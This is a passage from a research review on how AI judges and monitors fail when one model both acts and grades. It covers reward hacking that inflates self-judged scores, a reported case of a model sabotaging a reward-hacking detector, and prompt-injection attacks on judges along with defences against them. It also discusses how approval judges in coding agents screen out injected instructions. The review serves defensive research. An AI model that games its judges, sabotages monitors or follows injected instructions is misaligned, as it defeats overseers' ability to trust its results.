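A separate GPT-3.5 judge with the same weights and rubric, shown one essay at a time, stayed close to the human scores, so the inflation must have depended on the earlier rounds in the conversation. Pan and colleagues then varied how many previous rounds the author and judge could see. When both saw the same number, there was a clear gap between the judge's scores and the human scores, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though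 one of them had more text to read than when both saw one.

They suggest that a shared history leads the author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and people still saw some improvement in its later essays. The experiment always used the same model for both roles, so it doesn't show whether a different model reading the same history would have made the same mistake.

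## Do shared weights spread the damage or limit it?

When one model both acts and judges, whatever corrupts the actor may also corrupt the judge, because the model has the same blind spots in both roles and so approves the mistakes it tends to make. Training on its own verdicts also ties the roles together, because a wrong verdict changes the weights that produce the next one. However, a theorem from August 2026 implies that sharing weights reduces the ways training can exploit a reward.

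### Wrong answers that also fool other judges

If the blind spots came mainly from shared weights, wrong answers that a model learned to write because it accepts them as correct should rarely be accepted by a different model. Zhou tested this by having judges that took no part in the training score the answers that Qwen3-4B wrote before and after the self-play loop. The last column gives the fooled fraction, which is how far a judge's false-positive rate moved from its starting value towards 100%.

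| Judge | Relation to the policy | False-positive rate, before → after | Discrimination, before → after | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Same model | 65% → 91% | 0.31 → 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | Same family, larger | 59% → 83% | 0.36 → 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | Same family, larger | 57% → 77% | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Other family | 76% → 92% | 0.21 → 0.05 | 0.65 |
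| Llama 3.1 8B | Other family | 48% → 57% | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.17 |

All five judges accepted more wrong answers after the training, so the loop had exploited weaknesses that language-model judges share. After training, 255 wrong answers newly fooled the 4B Qwen, Gemma and Llama judges together. In 117 of these cases, none of the three had accepted the policy's answer before training.

False-positive rates rose by 20 to 26 points for the Qwen judges, 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama, but these differences don't establish an effect of model family. Gemma had accepted 76% of wrong answers at the start, which left little room for a rise, and its fooled fraction is higher than those of the two larger Qwen models. Only Llama clearly differs from the others, and one model isn't enough to attribute the difference to its family. Llama's true-positive rate also fell, from about 75% to 65%, which accounts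 for slightly more than half of its lost discrimination.

Errors also transferred from Gemma to Qwen. When Gemma 3 12B trained on its own verdicts, Qwen3-4B's false-positive rate on the resulting wrong answers rose from 35% to 62% in one run and 64% in another. In a third run, where Gemma's own pass rate had not inflated, Qwen's false-positive rate was 31%, so training alone didn't make the answers more convincing to Qwen.

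On programming problems, a judge from another model family accepted more wrong programs than the model that wrote them did, even before any training against a judge. Qwen3-1.7B accepted 45% of its own wrong programs, while Gemma 3 12B accepted 60% of them and Qwen3-8B accepted 26%. All three accepted the same 16% of these programs, about 2.4 times the share expected if their errors were independent.

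A different judge reduced the damage in one comparison. When Zhou trained the Qwen policy with rewards from Llama's verdicts, the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was 40 points, compared with 61 points on the same test questions when the rewards came from Qwen's own verdicts. But Llama was stricter from the start, so the smaller gap may have little to do with its separate weights.

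### Errors within and across families

Other studies measure how often models make the same mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to this rate, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even after the analysis accounted for shared developers and architectures.

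Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The inflation tended to be larger for models from the judge's own company.

Researchers usually report an error correlation for judges. They record whether each of two judges was right or wrong on every item, then correlate the two records. A correlation of 0 means one judge's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 means both fail on exactly the same items.

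*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between nine judges from seven families. The judges decided how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other or contradicted it, and each item had labels from 100 people. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a test of which answer people prefer, the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs was larger, at 0.11.

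All nine judges were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. Some of these items may have no clear answer, since the "correct" label was whatever most people chose. But the judges' errors were also correlated on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, the average error correlation was 0.42 for leading judges from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading judge and a small open one. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Similar ability seems to matter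 more here than a shared developer, although the study didn't identify the cause.

Hossain and colleagues report two more results that bear more directly on shared weights. Two Qwen judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Five open models in the main set also each judged under two prompts. The correlation between one model's errors under its two prompts was 0.08 lower than the correlation between different models on RewardBench, but 0.19 higher on another dataset. A model can therefore make different mistakes under different prompts, even though its weights are the same.

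Part of the overlap in errors may come from the human ratings rather than the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language-model judges and a different kind of judge. The possible causes it lists include shared training, disagreement among the human raters, and the raters' unwritten conventions.

These correlations are for ordinary items, and attacks differ in how much they depend on the judge's weights. For example, an attacker who uses gradient search to find a string that works on the actor could gain more if the judge shares the actor's weights.

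### A model's own wrong answers

*Verification Mirage* provides the strongest evidence that identical weights add to the problem. Six open image-and-text models answered medical questions, and each model then judged the wrong answers of all six in a fresh context that hid the author. The paper adjusted for differences in how lenient the judges were and how believable each model's errors were. It found that the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A judge that accepted half of other models' comparable errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

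This could happen without the judges recognising their own work. When the models answered the questions again without seeing the earlier answer, they repeated the error, or gave a compatible one, in 79% of cases. A judge that misreads an image the same way twice will find that the candidate answer matches its own conclusion.

This effect is much larger than the family differences in Kohli's study, probably because the two studies measure different things. *Verification Mirage* covered only questions that a particular model had already got wrong, many of which required finding a small detail in an image. Kohli's judges classified sentences that none of them had written.

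Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-judging with judging within and across families, using nine sets of problems with known answers. They measured how much a judge helps when a system keeps generating answers until the judge accepts one:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

For Zhou's untrained Qwen3-4B, 72 of every 100 answers were accepted, and about 20 of those 72 (28%) were correct. The model's overall accuracy was 21%, so accepted answers were about 7 percentage points more accurate than its answers as a whole.

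In Lu and colleagues' tests, gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and could be largest when the judge came from another model family. Gains also shrank as the judge's own answers became more similar to the actor's. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves and models in the same family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

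Lu and colleagues suggest that a model may catch few errors in its own final answer because it has already corrected most of the errors it could detect while solving the problem. This explanation has little to do with bias in the judge. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models often check their work as they solve a problem, and phrases that indicate such a check appeared in 96% and 73% of their outputs, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

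### From one wrong verdict to the next

It is harder to show that training makes the damage build up. Self-play reinforces the accepted answers, not the verdicts, so the judge gets worse only if learning to write certain answers also changes how the model judges them.

Zhou's experiment shows little sign of this. The frozen copy of the original judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers written after training, close to the 91% in the table, so more convincing answers can explain nearly all of the rise. But the original weights produced every verdict in the first of the two rounds, so any change in the judge had little time to affect the result.

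Sharing parameters can still spread an exploit from one task to another. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies how training on one prompt affects a policy's behaviour on others, which can happen only through shared parameters. Sharing suppressed exploits that worked on few prompts and amplified those that worked on many. This fits Yue and Vance's results, in which the policy memorised arbitrary grading errors one by one but generalised errors about a whole type of question to new cases.

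A model that both acts and judges uses the same parameters for both roles, so an exploit with broad effects might change its verdicts as well as its answers. But *Wrong the Same Way* concerns prompts on which the policy can earn reward by cheating, so it doesn't show that the exploit affects the model's verdicts when it is asked to judge.

### Does learning to cheat change other behaviour?

Several studies examine whether a model that learns to exploit a reward also behaves differently in other settings. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of cheating on mostly harmless tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses the dataset, reports that it contains 1,073 tasks of 35 types and that only 100 of the tasks involve code. When the fine-tuned models could choose their grader, they tended to prefer lenient ones.

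This result shows which judge an actor prefers, not how strictly the actor itself judges. That preference would matter for an agent that can pick its own reviewer or write the reviewer's instructions, but a model in a fixed self-judging loop has no such choice.

Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking examined a more realistic case, in which a model learned to cheat in coding environments used in the company's own training. The cheating generalised to harmful behaviour in situations unrelated to the original tasks. In one test, the model sabotaged code for a tool meant to detect reward hacking. A model that helps build its own judge could do similar damage, though sabotaging a judge is different from giving a lenient verdict.

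The damage does not always spread so widely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking in code. It scored 0% on the paper's main measure of misalignment, the same as a version trained on examples without hacking. However, the paper does report some other misaligned behaviour, and an internal feature associated with toxic personas became more active.

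All three results make it plausible that learning to fool a judge could also change how a model judges. The direct test would count how many wrong answers from other authors the model accepts before and after it learns to cheat. None of the papers reports that measurement.

### Traits that pass through training data

Two models that started from the same weights may still influence each other after their weights diverge. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output never mentions it. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher told to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too.

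Researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. Cloud and colleagues observed it when the teacher and student had the same base model, but not when the base models differed. They argue that a student with the same starting weights as its teacher moves closer to the teacher when it imitates the teacher's output on any subject.

The effect matters most when a developer tries to separate the two roles by making an actor and a judge from the same base model. If the judge is later trained on text the actor wrote, it could pick up some of the actor's tendencies, even if a filter has removed everything suspicious. When a single model has both roles, the judge already has the actor's weights, so there is nothing to pass on.

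So far, this evidence is only suggestive for judges. The experiments did not test whether a habit of accepting a certain kind of error spreads, and such a habit is much more complex than a fondness for cats. The effect may also depend on the training method. The 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Zhou's self-play experiments also used LoRA. If the paper is right, experiments that use LoRA could show more transfer than training that updates all of a model's weights.

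### The theorem about shared weights

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* that sharing weights limits the damage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate planning problems from ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language that planning software can read. A program called a solver then looks for a plan. The model serves as an actor that writes the translation, a judge that predicts whether the solver will succeed, and an editor that repairs translations that fail. The three roles share about 95% of the parameters.

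The actor's reward is 1 if the solver succeeds and 0 if it fails, plus 0.3 times the judge's score. The actor can cheat by writing an easier problem than the one it was given, for example by weakening the goal, so that the solver finds a plan for the wrong task.

Zhang and colleagues ask how much unearned reward the actor could gain from one small change to its parameters. Let J be the actor's expected reward, C its true correctness and a a positive constant. They define

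g = ∇J − a∇C,

where ∇ gives the direction in parameter space in which a quantity rises fastest. The vector g is the part of the reward's slope that true correctness doesn't explain. A step of length 1 gains the most unearned reward when it points along g, and the gain then equals the length of g. If g has d components, each an independent random number with a typical size of σ, its expected length is about σ√d.

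An actor with its own separate model can change all P of its parameters, so its largest expected gain is about σ√P. With shared weights, the theorem counts only changes that leave the judge and editor unaffected. Those changes must lie in the h parameters that belong to the actor alone, so the expected gain is at most about σ√h. The separate actor's advantage is therefore

√(P ÷ h).

If 5% of the parameters were private to the actor, the ratio would be √20, or about 4.5. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the three roles split that 5% equally, so the actor has about 1.67% to itself and the ratio is about 7.7.

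### What the theorem assumes

In this system, the solver's results supply the judge's training labels. If an update makes the judge too generous, its predictions stop matching those results, and training pushes the shared weights back. This correction is why the judge is treated as a restraint on the actor.

A model trained only on its own verdicts has no such correction, even when an update raises its reward by making it a more lenient judge. The theorem covers only changes that don't affect the judge, so it excludes this kind of hacking and has little bearing on self-rewarding or self-play loops. It is more relevant to methods such as LaSeR, which trains a model's score for its own work to match an outside verifier's.

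The proof also assumes that the judge's and editor's training signals respond to every direction of change in the shared parameters. If they miss k directions, the bound becomes σ√(h + k). If they missed half of the directions, the ratio would fall from 7.7 to about 1.4. A real run could miss far more. The main run used about 12,000 solver interactions. Even if each interaction gave a thousand separate signals, together they could cover at most 12 million directions, while the shared part of the model has several billion parameters. The theorem avoids this problem by averaging over all the outputs the model might produce, but training responds only to the outputs that are sampled.

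Another assumption is that hacking is equally likely to succeed in every direction. In a trained network, a few directions can matter far more than the rest. In Ding's experiments on voting, removing a single shared direction was enough to prevent collapse. If the most effective exploit lies in a direction that the judge's training signal misses, blocking other directions makes little difference.

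Finally, the result applies to one small step from a fixed starting point, but judge hacking usually develops over hundreds of steps, during which both the policy and the slope of its reward change.

### Experiments that change who shares what

Zhang and colleagues also found that, without the judge, 33.3% of the translations the solver accepted did not match the original task, compared with 6.4% with the judge. The judge also tended to score faithful translations above unfaithful ones that the solver had accepted (AUC 0.89), although its training labels did not distinguish between them. These results support adding a judge, but they don't show that sharing weights between roles caused the improvement, because the versions with and without the judge both shared weights.

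In another test, three separate 7B models took the roles and solved 0% of one set of problems, compared with 71% for the shared model. Zhang and colleagues see this as consistent with the theorem. However, success meant that the solver found a valid plan for the translation. A cheating actor would be good at this, so more hacking should have produced many solved but unfaithful translations. An actor trained alone also solved nothing, so it is more likely that the separate actor never learned the task. The shared actor could also benefit from what its weights learned in the other two roles.

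None of these studies isolates the effect of shared weights on judge hacking. Zhou's replacement judges also differed from the policy in family or size. *Verification Mirage* compared entire models, so its judges differed in training as well as in whether they had written the answer. Neither of the two Qwen judges that differed only in their random seed had produced the work. Simonds and colleagues used a frozen copy of the policy as the judge, but did not repeat the experiment with a judge that changed along with the policy.

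## Can a judge be made harder to fool?

A developer can alter or screen the text before the judge reads it, retrain the judge, add more judges, or make the judge solve the task before it considers the candidate answer. Screening and retraining work best against attacks the developer already knows about. Extra judges help only if they make different mistakes. Making the judge solve the task first can limit errors much more tightly, but how much it helps depends on how well the judge can do the task.

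### Cleaning and screening the input

In a 2025 version of the benchmark RobustJudge, Li and colleagues tested seven defences. Four change the text the judge reads, and three try to detect an attack before the judge sees it. The main judge was OpenChat-3.5, an older open model. Without a defence, the benchmark's 15 attacks succeeded against it about 60% of the time on translation tasks.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
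|---|---|---|
| Retokenization | Splits the candidate's words into different tokens | 17% of attacks succeed |
| Delimiters | Puts markers around the candidate | 61% succeed |
| Sandwich | Repeats the judge's instructions after the candidate | 63% succeed |
| Added instructions | Strengthens the judge's instructions against manipulation | 61% succeed |
| Perplexity filter | Flags text that a language model finds improbable | Flags 53% of attacks and 57% of clean answers |
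| Windowed perplexity filter | Does the same for short stretches of text | Flags 62% of attacks and 60% of clean answers |
| Language-model detector | Asks a language model whether the text contains an attack | Flags 65% of attacks and 33% of clean answers |

The shares of clean answers follow from the precision and recall figures in the paper.

Markers, repeated instructions and added instructions made almost no difference. Li and colleagues rank retokenization among the most effective defences, but much of its apparent success comes from the benchmark's adjustment for changes in text quality. Under the simplest injection, the judge's average score fell by 0.55 points out of 10 with retokenization and by 0.70 points with delimiters, yet the attack's reported success rate was 0% with retokenization and 73% with delimiters. Since the judge behaved about the same in both cases, the gap must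 come mostly from the quality adjustment. Even by the benchmark's measure, an attack that combined several tricks succeeded every time against retokenization, and empty answers succeeded 90% of the time. Retokenization can also make a judge less accurate on honest answers.

The perplexity filters were no better than guessing. The language-model detector did better but needed an extra model call for every candidate. It caught all the strings found by gradient search, which tend to look like gibberish, but only 13% of the answers that another language model had rewritten to raise the judge's score.

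These tests did not include attackers who adapt to the defence. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a perplexity check, an instruction filter and a moderation filter each let through a significant share of adaptive attacks on judges. Detectors that protect language models in general have the same weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated search with access to the detector's confidence succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors tested.

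### The same judge under different prompts

Li and colleagues also compared judge prompts. They ran three injection attacks on translation tasks, using three common judge templates and a fourth they optimised themselves. The table shows the average success rate of the attacks.

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
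| Qwen2.5 7B | 12% | 15% | 10% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 1% | 43% | 1% |

The choice of template changed the average by 44 percentage points for Mistral and 42 for Llama. For one attack, which makes the grading look already finished, Mistral's rate ranged from 14% to 96%. No standard template was safest for every model. Arena-Hard gave Llama its lowest rate and Mistral its highest, so a developer can't assume that a template tested on one judge will protect another.

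A program built the optimised template by starting from Arena-Hard and changing one component at a time, such as the judge's role or the scoring criteria. It kept the changes that best resisted one attack on OpenChat-3.5 in Chinese-to-English translation. The resulting template also worked well for the other three judges, although OpenChat-3.5 still did better with Arena-Hard or Google Vertex. A template takes almost no effort to change, but these figures cover one kind of task and older models. Prompt changes have also had side effects elsewhere. For example, warning judges of web agents about invented progress made them reject more good work.

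### Training the judge on answers with no content

Zhao and colleagues, who found that judges accept blank spaces and solution openers, tried to remove the weakness by training. They started with a public set of 160,000 graded answers and randomly chose 20,000 of the questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each, and the researchers kept only the first sentence, which typically announced what the solution needed to find. They labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to the original set. They checked that none of the fragments matched the ten empty answers used for testing.

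They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the enlarged set. Multi-sub RM is a useful comparison because it has the same 7-billion-parameter base model but was trained on only the original 160,000 examples.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate on empty answers | Highest rate | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no judge training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM, ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
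| Master-RM-7B, with truncated answers | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM-32B, with truncated answers | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |

Training on ordinary graded answers produced most of the improvement in the average. The truncated answers mattered more for the worst case, which an attacker would look for, and did little harm to ordinary judging. On a public test of answer checking, Master-RM-7B was 94.5% accurate and Multi-sub RM was 95.0% accurate. Master-RM-7B was slightly more accurate on a harder version of the test.

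The training covers only one kind of bad answer. Zhao and colleagues point out that phrases near the end of a solution, such as claims to have checked the work, might fool a judge too, and they leave these to later research. Learning to reject answers with no content also would not teach a judge to find an arithmetic mistake in a complete and tidy answer.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) audited another trained judge on a wider range of bad answers. Without a deterministic check (a fixed program that verifies part of the verdict), the judge was 95.3% accurate on ordinary answers but gave undeserved credit to 15.1% of answers with no final answer and 21.2% of answers written to exploit its weaknesses. With the check, it still gave undeserved credit to 11.5% of answers with no final answer. This shows that a judge with specialised training and high accuracy on ordinary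 answers can still credit bad ones. It doesn't show that Master-RM would fail in the same way, because the two judges were trained differently.

Reward models, which output a score instead of writing a verdict, also have weaknesses that vary by type of attack. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them on pairs of good and manipulated answers. On average they preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, but each did poorly on at least one type of attack. One model chose the good answer only 21% of the time when the attack removed expressions of uncertainty. *HARVE* proposes repairing a model by editing the part that turns its internal activity into a score, which takes less compute than full retraining.

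Sometimes a narrow repair is enough. In training runs for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, a policy learned to put increasingly complicated code into its tool calls until the judge wrongly accepted them. The researchers added a general check on style, which stopped this exploit and prevented further hacking in their follow-up runs. But in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, blocking one exploit delayed the next by only 10 or 20 steps. The results may differ because of how many other exploits each policy could easily find.

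### Adding more judges

A panel of judges should be harder to fool than one judge if its members make different mistakes. When their errors are correlated, a panel contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

By this measure, Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and ten open models tested by Hossain and colleagues were equivalent to about 3.5. More judges of the same kind would add little, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as k grows. Even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges in Kohli's case and 4.9 in Hossain's.

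Those figures come from ordinary items. Zhou tested a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B that accepted an answer only if all three did. The test used wrong answers that Qwen3-4B had learned to write by training on its own verdicts. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 44% before training to 55% after it in the run Zhou reports in most detail, and from 44% to 65% on average over three runs.

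The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than the 57% that Llama accepted alone. If the three judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47%. Requiring agreement also made the panel reject some correct answers. It accepted about 75% of them before training and 64% afterwards, so by then it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Zhou then made the panel's unanimous verdict the reward, which trained the policy to satisfy all three judges at once. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73% on a smaller set of questions. The rate for a larger Qwen judge that was not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%. True accuracy did not change.

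### Why counting votes can't remove a shared flaw

A panel could accept an answer when one member accepts it, when most do, or only when all do. Zhou proves that none of these rules can protect a panel whose members share the same flaw. The argument has four steps:

1. Each judge becomes more likely to accept a wrong answer as the answer looks more plausible.
2. Under any of these rules, an extra vote to accept never causes the panel to reject, and the panel always accepts when every member does.
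3. Training makes wrong answers look more plausible, so each member's chance of accepting them rises. The panel's chance therefore can't fall.
4. If an answer is plausible enough that every member is almost certain to accept it, the panel is almost certain to accept it too.

Suppose three judges each have a 50% chance of accepting a clumsy wrong answer and a 95% chance of accepting a polished one. Suppose also that their votes are independent for answers of equal polish, which is the best case for the panel. A unanimous rule then accepts 12.5% of the clumsy answers but 86% of the polished ones. A majority rule accepts 50% and 99%, respectively. With ten judges, a unanimous rule would accept only about 0.1% of the clumsy answers but still 60% of the polished ones. A bigger panel raises the level of polish an answer needs, but answers can still reach that level.

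The proof assumes that every judge responds to the same signal, plausibility. A panel could avoid its conclusion by including a judge that rejects polished wrong answers for another reason, such as having worked out the correct answer independently.

### Making the judge answer first

In commit-first judging, the judge first writes its own answer to the task, then compares it with the candidate. It accepts the candidate only if the two match.

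This puts a limit on false positives if the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate. Suppose the candidate is wrong. The judge accepts it only if its own answer is the same, so the judge must be wrong as well. Therefore

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy on the problems where the candidate is wrong.

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the grade-school problems when it could reason without seeing a candidate answer. If it judged candidates by comparing them with its own answers, it would accept a wrong one on at most about 7% of the problems. The actual rate should be lower, because two wrong answers to the same problem often differ.

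Zhou compared two prompts that asked the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring. The first let the judge give a score without committing to an answer, and its false-positive rate was 71.9%, ten times the limit. If the judge was following its instructions, the candidate must have influenced the judge's own solution. The second made the judge write its answer in a fixed format before any comparison. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the candidate was still visible. That figure comes from 128 questions, so it represents only about one accepted mistake.

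A larger test gave similar results. When the judge solved all 1,319 problems without seeing the candidate answers, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones. When Llama 3.1 8B had to commit to an answer first, its discrimination also rose, from 0.08 to 0.91, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

The method also prevented false rewards when used in training. Zhou repeated the self-play training but rewarded only answers that matched the judge's independent solution. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat.

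With Gemma 3 12B as the policy, Qwen3-4B solved the problems independently and accepted about 0.5% of the wrong answers. The same Qwen model had accepted 62% to 64% of the misleading answers from the earlier Gemma runs when it only scored them. However, it had up to 2,048 tokens for solving a problem and only 256 for scoring an answer, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

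### When judge and actor miss the same problems

The limit depends on the judge's accuracy on the problems the actor gets wrong, which may be much lower than its overall accuracy. Suppose a judge is right on 93 of 100 problems and an actor on 90. If the judge's seven errors are all on problems the actor also gets wrong, the judge could accept up to seven of the actor's ten wrong answers, a false-positive rate of 70%.

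Zhou's main experiment avoided most of this overlap. The judge and the policy had the same weights, but their abilities differed greatly because only the judge could reason in writing. A policy that could reason as freely as its judge would probably miss more of the same problems, and Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the protection.

A judge that usually can't solve the task doesn't benefit from committing to its own solution first. In Zhou's experiment with 16 programs per problem, committing first reduced the gap between the share judged correct and the share that passed hidden tests from 38 percentage points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 59 points to 64. It rose to 66 when the smaller judge had to write a full program instead of a sketch.

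Programs also show why the final answer must be easy to match. Two correct programs can look entirely different, so the judge has to decide whether they do the same thing. The judge can get this wrong even when its own program is correct, and the limit above doesn't account for such errors.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same dependence with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to small programming tasks in batches of eight, and the two highest-scoring solutions guided the next batch. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests determined which solutions were correct. Each run produced 96 solutions, and the table shows how many scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

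| Task | Ordinary judging, two runs | Commit-first judging, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the interval task, the faulty programs merged ranges that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge quoted the faulty line and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. With commit-first judging, Opus compared the candidates with its own correct solution and no longer made this mistake.

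In the duration task, the judge's own program accepted badly formed text, so solutions with the same fault matched it and scored highly. In one run, the final solutions scored 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same as the judge's program, but averaged 0.99 from the evaluator. There were only a few hidden tests, so the exact match is weaker evidence than it appears, but the rise in accepted faulty programs occurred in both runs.

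Gozel suggests first testing the judge by asking it to solve the tasks and scoring its solutions with hidden tests. This cost about 15 pence for Opus and 3 pence for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither model solved the duration task in three attempts. Haiku solved the interval task in all three attempts, and Opus in only one. This fits the result that Haiku let through just 4 faulty solutions under ordinary judging, instead of 90 or more.

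The test is less reassuring about commit-first judging by Opus. The judge commits to one solution at the start of a run, and a model that solves the task one time in three could easily have committed to a wrong one. Three attempts are also too few to measure a success rate well. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated judges, published the hidden tests and the records of each run so that others could check the results.

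Developers don't seem to have adopted the method widely. Gozel examined the default judge prompts in eight popular evaluation frameworks and found 24 for tasks where committing first would make sense, but none required it. Nine told the judge to work through the problem with the candidate already in view. A similar prompt in Zhou's study left the false-positive rate at 71.9%. All nine contain the same typing error, which shows that they derive from one prompt.

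### Work without a single right answer

An essay or a research report has no final answer to match. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric instead, writing the criteria before it reads the candidate, but leaves this for later work. The usual score for a rubric, as *Rubric Dropout* defines it, is

score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria.

A requirement missing from the rubric has no effect on the score. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names the right capital, so an answer that does so but adds a false statement can still receive full marks. *RubricArmor* uses an adversarial process to expose and repair such gaps while a model is writing the rubric.

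A model could find more of the gaps by reading the answers first, but then its criteria would no longer be independent of them. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), the prompt for writing a rubric includes the responses that the rubric will grade, along with an instruction not to repeat them. The responses can still influence which criteria the model chooses.

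Even with a good rubric written in advance, the judge must decide whether an answer meets each criterion, so its biases can still affect the score. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies wrote long self-assessments to fool rubric judges, and the researchers added criteria against this. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite evidence that a fixed rubric becomes outdated as the policy changes.

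For factual questions, a judge can look for outside evidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets a judge accept its own verdict if it is confident, search the web if it isn't, and give no verdict if it remains uncertain. The method sets confidence thresholds that limit, with high probability, the share of given verdicts that are wrong. But if the thresholds were set on ordinary answers, that limit may not hold for answers that a policy has learned to write for that judge. Each abstention also leaves an answer for someone else to check.

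Judges can also run code or use automatic tests, although a policy can exploit those too. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) had three leading models try to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks without seeing the code that checked the results. The models found exploits in 409 of the tasks (22%). In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found exploits in 47 of 89 tasks. The paper proposes having a weaker model repeatedly repair the checks so that they resist stronger models. Each repair needs its own test, because a stricter check can also reject honest solutions.

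## What must be kept apart when one model acts and judges?

A developer who uses one model as both actor and judge can still separate the two roles by running the judge in its own conversation or on different weights. The developer can also give the judge's verdicts little or no effect on the reward, or have something other than the model decide what counts as correct. Each choice prevents a different failure, so none of them can replace the others.

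### Separate conversations

A fresh context removes most of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when a model reviewed an action in its own turn. The developer still has to decide what to copy into the new conversation. A judge that sees more of the session can understand an action better, but it also reads more text that the actor or an attacker wrote.

Anthropic withholds much of the session from the approval judge in its coding agent, Claude Code, while OpenAI says the reviewer in its own agent, Codex, typically sees a wider range of material.

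| Material from the session | Claude Code's judge | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Shown | Shown |
| Agent's commands and other tool calls | Shown | Relevant ones shown |
| Agent's prose | Withheld | Progress updates shown |
| Output of the agent's tools | Withheld | Relevant output shown |

Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from the judge because the agent could argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It withholds tool output because hostile instructions usually enter a session that way. Suppose the agent reads a file containing an instruction to send secret settings to an outside address, and tries to follow it. The judge can block the command without seeing the file, because the user never asked for the settings to be sent. But if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user didn't name, the judge can't tell without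 the tool output whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

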